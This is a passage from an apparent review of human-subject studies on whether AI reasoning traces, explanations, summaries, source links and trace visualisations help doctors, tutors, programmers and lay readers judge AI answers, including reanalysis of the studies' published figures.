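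GPT-4 is not a reasoning model, and these explanations were not raw traces. GPT-4 was prompted to write out its steps, and its explanations averaged 189 words. DeepSeek-R1 wrote twice as much about a simple arithmetic problem involving bolts of fibre. The experiment therefore shows how short, orderly explanations affect specialists, and raw traces may help them less.

### Did the steps help doctors spot errors?

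Seeing the AI's reasoning steps did not make doctors any more likely to reject a wrong diagnosis. Doctors who saw the steps followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, while those who saw only the answer followed between 25.0% and 30.6%. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless think the steps helped doctors catch errors. In their account, a doctor who can read the reasoning compares it with what they know, follows it when it is sound and overrides it when it is flawed.

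The published percentages and group sizes make it possible to work out the underlying counts:

| | Bare answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses followed | 320 of 360 (89%) | 340 of 368 (92%) |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 34 of 120 (28%) | 28 of 92 (30%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Both groups were good at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, and the steps barely changed that. Right diagnoses that the doctor followed made up 66.7% of all responses in the bare-answer group and 73.9% in the steps group, which accounts for the entire 7.2-point difference in accuracy. About 4.4 points of that difference arose because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out steps, instead of 15. The other 2.8 points arose because doctors in the steps group accepted right diagnoses slightly more often.

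Doctors in the two groups therefore gave about the same share of right answers by correcting GPT-4. The steps group had four wrong diagnoses to correct and the bare-answer group had five, so the steps group may have corrected errors at a slightly higher rate. Four or five cases are too few to tell, especially since the two groups did not see all the same ones.

Because GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct. The steps still had an advantage over the bare answer. This is some evidence that the steps helped, but the same result would appear if experts accepted more correct diagnoses without catching more wrong ones.

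The researchers also ran an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare answer, 94.0% with the steps and 95.8% with the list, and the steps had no significant effect. The researchers reasonably object that this comparison drops the cases where AI support made the most difference. It is also a poor test of catching errors because it probably included few of them. Doctors who saw the list usually followed wrong diagnoses, so they could hardly have reached 95.8% unless GPT-4 was right about nearly all of these cases.

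Doctors handled wrong diagnoses much better with the steps than with the list. But they did just as well with the bare answer, so the list probably made them worse at rejecting errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options feels complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. The list was slightly longer than the steps and also gave reasons, so neither length nor having reasons explains the difference.

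The results on faulty explanations fit their account least well. In the steps group, eight of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses came with an explanation that contained an error. Doctors followed these diagnoses 94.0% of the time, and followed the correct diagnoses with correct explanations 90.8% of the time. They were right to follow both, but if they had been judging each diagnosis by its steps, the errors should have put some of them off. They could see the scans and may have checked the diagnoses against those instead. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups.

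### Text that makes experts more lenient

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the AI's accuracy constant, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the text shown with its answers. They asked 47 trained tutors to judge whether another tutor had praised a student effectively, which mostly means praising effort rather than talent. GPT-4 labelled each piece of praise as effective or not, and the researchers arranged for it to be correct on 16 of every 20. Each tutor worked under several conditions, including one with only the label and one with a written justification.

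The tutors followed 79% of right labels and 66% of wrong ones when they saw the label alone, and 84% and 75% when they also saw the justification. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity fell from about 0.4 to about 0.3 and they became more lenient. Across all 95 participants, 48 of whom were not tutors, the justification significantly increased acceptance of both right and wrong labels but did not significantly improve accuracy. The tutors spent about 10 seconds on each judgement with the justification and 6 without it.

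Leniency does little harm when the AI is usually right, and can even look like an improvement. The tutors' accuracy rose from 70.3% to 72.6% when they saw the AI's justification, but they would have scored 80% by copying the AI. If the AI had been wrong half the time, the same habits would have made them slightly less accurate with the justification than without it.

Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, report that doctors reading chest X-rays placed more trust in explanations that pointed to a particular area of the image than in more general ones, whether or not the AI's advice was right.

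Explanations did not help programmers either. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's output meets a condition. Each participant saw a short function, its documentation and a model-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly. Some assertions came with a plain-English comment.

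Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. For example, one function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. An incorrect assertion about this function looked reasonable but failed whenever an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

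Comments did not improve these judgements, even when they described the assertion exactly. An exact comment on a wrong assertion repeats the mistake in English. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) makes the same point about researchers who check generated code against the model's own explanation of it, and calls the method circular. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions were worse. Participants who read them were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who read no comment, though only the difference from exact comments was statistically significant. They were also more confident, at 4.25 out of 5 compared with 3.99. Trace summaries leave things out too, so products that show only summaries may mislead users in the same way, although these comments were a sentence or two long and described code rather than reasoning.

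### Doctors with newer systems

*Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test with a reasoning model. Six radiologists diagnosed 500 patients from written descriptions of their brain scans, once unaided and once with DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis and reasoning. With R1, their accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6%, and the typical reading time fell from 61 to 53 seconds. R1 changed the diagnosis in 128 cases, from wrong to right in 104 and from right to wrong in 24.

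This is a large gain, but nobody saw R1's diagnosis without its reasoning, so the reasoning may have contributed nothing. In a larger set of reports, R1 alone was completely right for 87.1% of patients when it gave a single diagnosis, and doctors who deferred to it would also have improved a great deal. Deference would explain the faster reading at least as well as careful checking would.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured deference directly, using the ratios proposed by Schemmer and colleagues. They had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answers with links to the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it had retrieved. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians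 who had been wrong adopted right advice 64.3% of the time. Those who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice 64.6% of the time and gave in the other 35.4%. By contrast, the people judging hotel reviews for Schemmer and colleagues followed right advice hardly more often than wrong advice.

The average hides a sharp split:

| The physician thought | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
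|---|---|---|
| At least one source supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No source supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

It was reasonable for physicians to pay attention to the sources, because the AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign support at random, so the sources may not fully explain these changes. Physicians already inclined to agree with the AI may have read the source more generously.

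*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of explanations in medical imaging, found that correct explanations also misled people into agreeing with the AI when its advice was wrong. True statements about a scan can make a false conclusion seem credible, so a supervisor who checks each step of a trace but not whether the conclusion follows may accept a wrong answer.

Wrong AI advice also lowers the performance of doctors trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half the physicians the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored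 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the planted errors didn't affect performance on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

### Knowledge and suspicion

Experience matters most when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Every experience group normally rated about 80% correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which built trust in the system, so accuracy may fall less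 in practice.

An expert may resist wrong advice because they know something that contradicts it, or because they are reluctant to take advice from a machine. Such reluctance also leads them to reject right advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI lowered dermatology professionals' accuracy by 7 points, compared with 17 for non-experts on a task about art. The professionals' smaller drop may reflect reluctance more than expert judgement, because they rarely changed their minds at all. On average they gave up a right answer for wrong advice about 15% of the time, and a wrong answer for right advice only 10% of the time.

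Ear specialists showed a milder version of this in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. When the AI disagreed with them about an image, professors rejected its advice in 34% of cases and senior residents in 16%. Professors were right in 11 of 26 rejections and senior residents in 14 of 30, so professors rejected the AI's advice more often but were no more likely to be right when they did. Junior residents were right in only 8 of 48 rejections, so training had made a difference, though not between the two senior groups.

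Chen and colleagues' tutors are the clearest example of professional training making people defer less to the AI without helping them tell when it was wrong. Working alone, the tutors judged praise no better than non-tutors (70% and 71% correct). When shown the AI's label, they followed fewer wrong suggestions than non-tutors did, but also fewer right ones. Both groups were about equally able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, with a sensitivity of about 0.4.

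Asking experts to be careful is therefore unlikely to be enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians in Japan were asked to decide in each case whether to trust the AI. They decided correctly 61.5% of the time, and their diagnoses were no more accurate than those of ten physicians who weren't asked (41.5% and 46%, not a significant difference). A warning about a particular case seems to work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians reviewed cases with six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation based on the verdicts of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest.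 The trial didn't test the two kinds of information separately, but the benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could not have shown which recommendations were wrong.

Knowledge can serve the same purpose as that rating when it gives the reader something to check a step against. Kaufman and Murali watched ten more programmers think aloud as they judged assertions. Participants tended to find assertions easier when they could compare them clause by clause with the documentation, as when one noticed that "we are missing the requirement that they are all integers". When participants relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. Years of experience did not predict accuracy in the main experiment, perhaps because everyone had the same documentation to refer to and the hard part was using it.

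Researchers can't easily take away an expert's knowledge to see how it affects their grading, but they can give that knowledge to a model or withhold it. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had medical experts write out the reasoning steps for 500 difficult questions. A language model then graded other models' reasoning on those questions, with and without the experts' steps for comparison. Without the steps, it gave all twelve models high marks, between 0.82 and 0.91 out of 1, and its scores for individual answers hardly correlated with the experts' scores (0.01 to 0.27). With the steps, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. The reasoning was the same both times, so the grader needed the experts' steps to judge it well.

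People who have that knowledge don't always use it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses written by an AI. The analysts began by reading what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they turned to whether the results made sense. A trace helps with the first kind of check, but a fluent trace may never look wrong enough to prompt the second. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study had the patient's scans from the start, which may explain how those who saw only GPT-4's answer rejected most of its wrong diagnoses.

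## Do traces help non-experts judge an answer?

Most people who consult a chatbot have nothing to check its answer against, unlike radiologists, who have the patient's scans, so they may have to judge the answer by the text around it alone. To study how that text affects people, Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten logical-reasoning problems from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. Participants had to consult an AI assistant on every problem before moving on. The assistant got five of the ten right, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 5.

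One group saw only the assistant's answer, another saw its full reasoning trace, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer. The averages were:

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
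| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Area under the curve | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The fairest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because GPT-5 was the assistant in both conditions. The summary raised trust by about a fifth of a point but did not improve people's scores.

The full-trace group solved 0.7 fewer problems than the answer-only group, but the trace may not be the reason. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its raw traces, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for this group. It got the same number of problems right as GPT-5, but its style and mistakes may have differed. This group also had to press a button to see the assistant's answer, and could continue without pressing it. Fernandes and colleagues expected the button to make people think for themselves, so they find the lower score even more striking. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the trace,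 the model or the button.

Participants in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and those with higher estimates had not done noticeably better. Their confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. All three Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 someone would get by saying "50%" every time. People who reported planning and monitoring their own thinking while working with the AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did, so when people say they check AI output carefully, that is weak evidence that they do.

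These scores count correct final answers, so they don't show how often people accepted the assistant's right answers versus its wrong ones.

### Do traces persuade or inform?

Palod and colleagues measured exactly that. Each of their participants, all high-school graduates, saw eight hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and said whether each answer was correct. The researchers planned for 25 people in each of five conditions. The published percentages fit the following counts:

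| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 96 (60%) | 52 of 96 (54%) | 47% | 0.2 |
| Raw trace | 75 of 100 (75%) | 54 of 100 (54%) | 42% | 0.6 |
| Trace summary | 66 of 100 (66%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | 44% | 0.4 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74 of 100 (74%) | 58 of 100 (58%) | 44% | 0.4 |
| Dual explanation, for and against | 65 of 96 (68%) | 45 of 96 (47%) | 41% | 0.5 |

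Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures for raw traces don't fit this well, since text that only persuaded people would have raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With the trace, people accepted about 15 more of every 100 right answers and no more of the wrong ones. In another table in the paper, where the figures differ slightly, acceptance of right answers rose from 60.9% to 76.0% and acceptance of wrong ones from about 53% to 55% (calculated from the precision figures). On either set of figures, nearly all the extra acceptance went to right answers.

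The verdict fits the post-hoc explanations better, since they raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4.

Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust. But in their results, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge.

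All of the study's significance tests use the dual explanation as the baseline, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. A rough test of that comparison, using the counts above, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the rise in right answers accepted and about 0.14 for the rise in correct judgements overall, from 53% to 60%. Both p-values are too low, because the test treats each person's eight responses as independent. The study is therefore too small to establish that traces inform people, but it offers little support for the claim that they only persuade.

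The practical warning still holds. People who saw a full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and 60% of their judgements were correct, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 47% of judgements were correct with the answer alone and 59% with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% and 64%. Few people claimed to know an answer, so the second comparison is especially uncertain. Still, a long trace could plausibly help readers who cannot solve the problem themselves and distract those who could have relied on their own answer.

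### Arguing for and against the answer

To produce the dual explanation, Palod and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 the question and R1's answer. They asked the model for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. They compare this to peer review, where a referee lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them.

People who saw both sides accepted the smallest share of wrong answers and had the lowest false trust of any condition. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted 7 points more of the right answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. The evidence for an improvement is mixed. The gain in correct judgements over the answer alone is significant in the main statistical model (p = 0.032), but a simple comparison of the percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0 points, which includes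 zero. The drop in wrong answers accepted is not significant by itself (p = 0.156).

People judged about as many answers correctly with the raw trace as with the dual explanation (p = 0.933 for the difference), although Palod and colleagues call the dual explanation the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the trace, the dual explanation lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about 7 points, so its readers were stricter but no better at telling them apart. That strictness is still useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

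The example printed in the paper suggests why readers might become stricter with right and wrong answers alike. R1 had evaluated an integral correctly. The argument against its answer lists mistakes that someone *might* make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part of the calculation, which would lead to another of the multiple-choice options. It doesn't identify any mistake that R1 made. Someone could write a similar list for almost any answer, and a reader who can't do the calculus can't tell an idle objection from a serious one.

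### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment on everyday facts. They asked 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, correctly half the time. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't, so these were post-hoc explanations, not traces.

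| Shown with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the top row, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more natural to people. This makes the experiment a hard test of whether text can overcome a mistaken hunch, and the rates would probably be better on ordinary questions.

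Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. As in the study of science problems, acceptance rose more for right answers, but here overreliance also rose from an already high level. Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta was wrong, people had a follow-up question 65% of the time without an explanation and 28% with one, and an explanation raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7.

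Sources were the only addition that made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People opened at least one link in only about 28% of cases. If the links affected only those who clicked, more than a third of them would have had to change their minds to produce the 10-point fall in wrong answers followed. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that fall, and people clicked slightly less.

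Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations for right answers did. One explanation for the Brazil question began by answering yes, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues noticed these contradictions after collecting the explanations and did not plant them, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. They warn that people might miss a contradiction in a long or technical text.

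### Flawed steps and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one AI judgement about whether something in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable, along with the step-by-step reasoning behind it. The reasoning came from a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted errors in the rest by removing a necessary step, reversing a claim so that the reasoning contradicted itself, or adding a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied the verdict so that it matched the usual human judgement in half the cases and went against it in the rest.

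Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. The table shows how often they said yes:

| Reasoning | All cases | Verdict matched human judgement | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Lay readers can find many errors in a short text when asked to look. Missing steps are much harder to find because there is no text to point to. Six AI models that Park and colleagues tested also had difficulty, catching between 30% and 68% of missing steps. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in reasoning that the models wrote without interference. Some of these may not be real flaws, because a reader can often supply an obvious step, and the researchers accept that participants may have done so. But the finding matters for trace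 summaries, which leave steps out by design.

Readers were also more likely to report an error when they disliked the conclusion. They reported one in 27% of the intact reasoning that led to an unpopular verdict, compared with 4% when the verdict was the usual one. The gap between flawed and intact reasoning was similar for both verdicts (51 and 55 points for contradictions), so the verdict seems to have affected how ready people were to object more than how well they could tell good reasoning from bad. This is reasonable, because if a conclusion is wrong then a premise or a step must be too. But it means readers are least likely to object to a flawed trace when it reaches the conclusion they hoped for.

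People who missed an error relied on the reasoning almost as if it had been intact. Agreement with the verdict averaged 4.08 out of 7, compared with 4.21 for intact reasoning, and trust averaged 3.12, compared with 3.23. Among those who noticed the error, agreement averaged 3.30 and trust averaged 1.99. Part of this difference is probably because people who already disagreed with the verdict looked harder for a mistake.

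Park and colleagues also changed the tone of the reasoning by swapping words such as "might" and "perhaps" for others such as "clearly" and "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their stated trust hardly changed, so a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect.

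It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at finding errors. The averages for each tone appear to include the intact reasoning. People reported errors about 48% of the time across all four kinds of reasoning, compared with about 58% for the three flawed kinds alone. Some of the drop in reported errors may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. A cautious reading is that confident wording makes people more lenient. Summaries could unintentionally have this effect, as when the summary of R1's calculus trace dropped the model's doubt about a rule.

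### Fluency mistaken for understanding

Fernandes and colleagues favour fluency as the explanation for why accompanying text can make people accept a wrong answer more readily or feel surer of themselves. People judge how well they understand something partly by how smoothly it reads, so a well-written argument can make them think they understand a problem when they don't. Fernandes and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which fluent explanations increased people's sense of understanding but not their comprehension. They also compare traces to "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information but still affect people's trust.

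Two results from the other studies fit this account. Kim and colleagues asked how well each explanation justified Theta's answer, and the average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues asked whether the text had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Their published percentages can be turned back into counts:

| Text, and whether the reader found it helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
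|---|---|---|
| Raw trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Raw trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Dual explanation, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Dual explanation, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Readers who felt that a raw trace had helped them understand accepted nearly all answers, whether right or wrong. Those who felt that it hadn't helped were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the dual explanation, however, the readers who found it helpful judged better. Participants reported whether they had been helped after deciding whether the AI was right, so the decision may have shaped the feeling rather than the reverse. Still, this result gives readers some reason to be suspicious when a trace seems to make everything clear.

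Fernandes and colleagues' own experiment offers weaker evidence. Participants who saw a trace or a summary found the assistant more interesting and exciting, and the higher participants rated it on these qualities, the more they overestimated their scores. Once the researchers controlled for this enjoyment, trust had no significant link with overestimation. However, participants gave all these ratings after finishing the problems, so those who believed they had done well may have rated the assistant more highly as a result. A bigger difficulty is that the three groups gave almost the same estimates of their scores. The full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer problems.

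### Length and the cost of checking

Readers might also treat length as a sign of effort, and effort as a sign of quality. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people preferred longer and more detailed explanations, and suggest that training on human preferences has made language models wordy for this reason. Before their main experiment, they had 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. One said that the more explanation it gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

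In the LSAT experiment, 35% of the people with full traces mainly let the AI answer for them, compared with 28% of those with summaries. Fernandes and colleagues wonder whether full traces encouraged this by seeming thorough, but the difference could be due to chance, and people trusted full traces no more than summaries. About a tenth of the full-trace group complained that the text was long or confusing, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down". Palod and colleagues' participants called raw traces helpful 57% of the time, compared with 83% for the much shorter post-hoc explanations. So having some reasoning to read seems to matter more than its length.

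The remaining explanation is that checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. A participant who can collect the same payment by agreeing has little reason to work through several hundred words of algebra. Fernandes and colleagues discuss a version of this idea from Vasconcelos and colleagues, which they take to predict that long, effortful explanations should *reduce* undue reliance. They treat the full-trace group's poor results as evidence against it. But a reader who finds checking laborious may just as well skip it, which would produce the same results. Some participants' comments suggest this explanation. One said that the responses were so long that reading them thoroughly would take too much time. By contrast, 21% of the full-trace group and 29% of the summary group described working out their own answer and then comparing it with the AI's.

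The two explanations call for different remedies. If fluency is the main problem, making a trace easier to read could make readers more complacent, and Fernandes and colleagues recommend removing rhetorical touches that make traces sound human. If the main problem is the effort of checking, a trace should be as easy to check as possible. Kim and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on effort, because its source links made the facts easier to check without making the answer more fluent. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people who had links spent 1.4 minutes on a question, compared with 0.9 for people without links, and followed the wrong answer less often. So at least for simple facts, some people will check an answer if checking is easy enough.

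## Which ways of showing a trace help a reader find errors?

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, a layout that makes mistakes easier to find might help. Lim and colleagues compared six layouts by giving GPT-5 the same 140 problems with six different prompts. They kept the 27 problems for which all six replies ended in the right answer. For nine of these, they planted a single error in some of the replies, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Fifty people looked for the errors and then voted for the most helpful layout.

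| Format | Flawed traces questioned | Right step named | Correct traces questioned | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the bare question | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several separate solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
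| A series of smaller questions | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 11 |
| A general template, then its use | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 7 |

The third column covers only people who named a particular step. The other five voters saw no difference between the formats.

Readers located errors best and raised the fewest false alarms with plain text. The plan-then-solve format won the most votes, but readers did much worse with it on both measures. Yet in every format, they noticed that something was wrong at least 92% of the time. Their signal-detection sensitivity to whether a trace contained an error was about 2.8 with plain text and 2.6 with plan-then-solve. The format therefore mattered little for deciding whether to reject a trace, and much more for finding the step to correct. Plan-then-solve may mislead readers because it mentions the same quantity twice, once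 in the plan and again in the solution, so they can blame the wrong place.

These percentages are based on small counts. A rough test of the difference between plain text and a plan gives a p-value of about 0.004 for locating errors, but about 0.4 for false alarms, where the difference was only three responses. The first result is also less certain than it looks, because six formats allow 15 comparisons and some would appear strong by chance.

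The conditions were also unusually easy. The traces averaged about four steps, far fewer than a raw trace usually contains. The participants were students the principal investigator had recruited in class. Each looked for errors in one problem shown in all six formats, with some versions flawed and others correct. Someone who had just read a correct version could spot a flawed one by comparison, which a supervisor with a single trace can't do.

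Participants' votes support a milder conclusion than the sharp divergence between preference and performance that Lim and colleagues describe. Participants preferred the plan by only two votes, and plain text came first, with 16 votes, for making errors easiest to *detect*. The series of smaller questions came first for showing *where* the reasoning went wrong, and people located 90% of errors with it. But they didn't notice that it also led them to see errors that weren't there.

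### Steps that stand on their own

A more ambitious approach is to have the model write for the reader from the start. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted a model to write self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find a mistake, they write a correction there, and the model keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest.

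Schröppel tested this with 80 people, who each checked Llama 3.3 70B's answers to four school arithmetic problems. Two of the answers were correct and two were incorrect. One group saw the new format and the other saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

| | Self-contained steps | Ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust, out of 7 | 6.13 | 6.03 |
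| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| People who recognised at least one mistake | 13 of 37 (35%) | 24 of 43 (56%) |
| Wrong answers successfully corrected, among those people | 36% | 60% |

People found the new format significantly easier and more useful, but performed worse with it on every measure. None of the differences Schröppel tested was significant. Schröppel didn't test the difference in how many people recognised a mistake, for which a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.06. The two groups read different solutions, so one group's errors may have been harder to see. The study therefore doesn't show that self-contained steps make readers perform worse, but it gives no sign that they help. Both groups rated their trust above 6 out of 7 after reading answers, half of which were wrong.

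Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. A step that makes sense on its own has to repeat its context, and the new solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones, although some of that length was hidden markup.

### Grouping a long trace into phases

Another way to deal with length is to keep the full trace and add an outline. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that splits a DeepSeek-R1 trace into numbered steps at its line breaks. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and refining it, and settling on an answer. Gemini also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as "try alternative", and writes a one-sentence summary of each.

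The tool has two views. One fills the screen with a block for each phase, and clicking on a block shows its parts and then R1's original words. The other is a timeline in which longer phases take up more space.

Eighteen people each read three traces, one as raw text and one in each view. They described the model's strategy better with either view, earning a median grade of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". Participants also reported less effort with the views, though the difference was significant only for the blocks, and they took about as long as with the raw text.

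The views did not help people judge the answer. Of 18 people, 17 judged it correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. Felder and colleagues attribute this to easy questions, which left almost no room for improvement. One of the larger measured benefits was in saying what share of the trace R1 had spent on checking. People using the blocks came within 0.3 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for the raw text, but the tool displayed the share on the screen, so they could read it instead of estimating it.

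A map can still show a supervisor where to look. In two of the three traces, checking and refining made up 65% and 88% of the steps. One participant noticed that R1 had solved every problem by the end of the second phase, so a reader short of time could start there and check the later phases only for changes to the answer.

That strategy relies on accurate labels. In an example from Felder and colleagues, R1 works out that a girl needs $5 more for a wallet, then repeats the sums and rereads the question without changing anything. The tool labels three of these passages "correction", although it reserves that label for fixing something and has another, "re-examine", for checks that make no progress. Someone who read only the labels would think R1 had made several mistakes. The original text is two clicks away, but a reader has no particular reason to open it.

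### Why readers prefer formats that don't help them

Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the visual views to raw text. Schröppel's participants also rated the new format more highly, though they performed no better with it. These preferences are understandable, because readers can tell how much effort a trace takes to follow but don't know how many errors they missed unless someone tells them afterwards. Their ratings of helpfulness therefore mostly reflect how easy the trace was to follow.

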